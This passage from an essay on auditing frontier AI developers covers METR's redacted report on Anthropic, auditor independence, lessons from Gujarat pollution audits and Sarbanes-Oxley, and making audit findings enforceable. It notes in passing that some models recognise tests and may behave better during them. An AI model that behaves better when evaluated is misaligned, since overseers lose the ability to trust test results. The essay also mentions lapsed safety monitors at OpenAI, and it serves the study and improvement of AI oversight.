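A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full version. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused. White summarised the main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

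Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger METR was measuring. But it doesn't explain why an elected committee couldn't read the report in confidence. Financial and nuclear regulators routinely handle commercial secrets. Until some public body can do the same here, everyone outside the two organisations has to trust METR, which makes its independence very important.

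### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company that hires them. This can bias the audit even if neither side is corrupt. The company can prefer auditors known for being reasonable, and the auditor can give the company the benefit of the doubt on close questions.

METR's work for Anthropic and Transluce's for OpenAI are unpaid, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but other ties remain. Evaluators need access to frontier models, which only a few companies can grant. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. That standard would be hard to meet in a field this small, where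 many of the people who can evaluate frontier models have worked or lived with people who build them.

#### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much the payment arrangement matters comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat requires many factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and factories used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

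1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
3. Other inspectors returned unannounced to some factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest in the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

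Pollution at the factories in the new system also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations. It fell most at the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish and could order to close. More honest reports therefore changed what factories did partly because the reports went to a regulator with power over them.

The experiment tested the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The larger problem in applying its results to AI is that the back-checks relied on a physical measurement that a second inspector could repeat. Evaluators can repeat a model test or recheck a log, but they can't do the same for a judgement that severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally doesn't depend on measurement, though, and the leading AI companies could easily afford a common fund.

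#### Financial auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so disputing the accounts could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors, but set rules for the relationship. Independent directors, not managers, must hire and oversee the auditor. An audit firm can't sell its client certain other services, such as designing the client's financial systems. The partner in charge must change every five years, and a member of the audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial job with the client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers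 audit firms, inspects their work and can ban them.

Inspection has not eliminated inadequate audits. In 2023 the board found that firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. But the board now publishes a count of these failures, and nobody does that for AI evaluators.

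Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The evidence from Gujarat suggests starting with payment. That would also be the hardest change for companies to accept voluntarily, because they would lose control over who audits them.

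### An auditor requirement without rules for auditors

The White House accord requires an outside auditor but doesn't set a standard for the audit, require the auditor to be licensed or oblige the company to publish the result. On 31 December, a company could hire a firm with little experience of AI, ask it only whether certain controls exist, receive the report in private and still truthfully announce that it had an outside auditor.

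Some audit executives want stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then reports favourably on them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly calls for "rules for people like me" in its headline, and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less.

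Both pieces come from businesses that sell audits. Schellman provides the kind of accredited assessment that Desai recommends, so a rule requiring accreditation would probably bring it customers. The Gujarat results still support much of the argument. But a rule modelled on existing audit credentials could favour large firms that are good at checking paperwork over small groups that know how to get a model to misbehave. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise, and a licence could approve teams that combine them.

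Conflicts of interest already exist. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell services built on it. Accenture may keep its evaluators separate from that business. But the rules for financial auditors would normally disqualify a firm that had a joint business like this with a client, whereas the accord leaves that decision to the companies.

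### What turns a finding into an obligation?

An audit can reveal a breach, but the auditor can't punish it. When METR wrote that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold, Anthropic did not have to agree or do anything differently. The accord's auditors, who report to the company's own board, would also be unable to hold back a release.

People may rely on a clean report for more than the auditor checked. PwC's favourable report on Facebook's privacy controls is a warning of this risk. Brundage and colleagues also note that AI models and the software around them change so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest attaching explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave better during one, so a good result doesn't guarantee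 good behaviour later.

Publishing an audit finding is the easiest way to give it consequences. Customers, employees and journalists can react to it, and regulators can use it as a starting point. A company that has called its controls effective may also face a deception claim if a published audit contradicts it. But publication alone relies on the company's concern for its reputation, and heavy redaction weakens the effect.

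A duty to respond goes further, requiring the company either to accept each finding and fix the problem by a stated date or to explain publicly why it disagreed. Failing to respond would itself be a breach, and would be easy to prove. The duty wouldn't let the auditor run the company, and it would be useful where the evidence is uncertain, as with Anthropic's threshold.

An audit finding can bind an unwilling company only if someone with legal power receives it. In financial auditing, the Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has declined to approve them, so the auditor's refusal has serious consequences even though the auditor can't fine anyone. The FRONTIER Act would apply part of this idea to AI by having assessors' findings on the largest developers go directly to the Department of Commerce.

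If an AI auditor's refusal had the same force, no model could be sold without approval. That would be risky while audit methods are so unsettled. A mistaken auditor could block a safe model, and companies would press much harder for lenient auditors. It makes more sense to start by checking compliance, where auditors can be fairly sure of their facts.

Suppose an auditor found that a developer's monitors had not run on a set of internal tests, as happened at OpenAI in July. The auditor would tell the board and the regulator on the same day. The company would have, say, 30 days to publish its response, and the regulator could demand the logs and order the company to stop those tests until the monitors worked. The auditor would need only the right to inspect and report.
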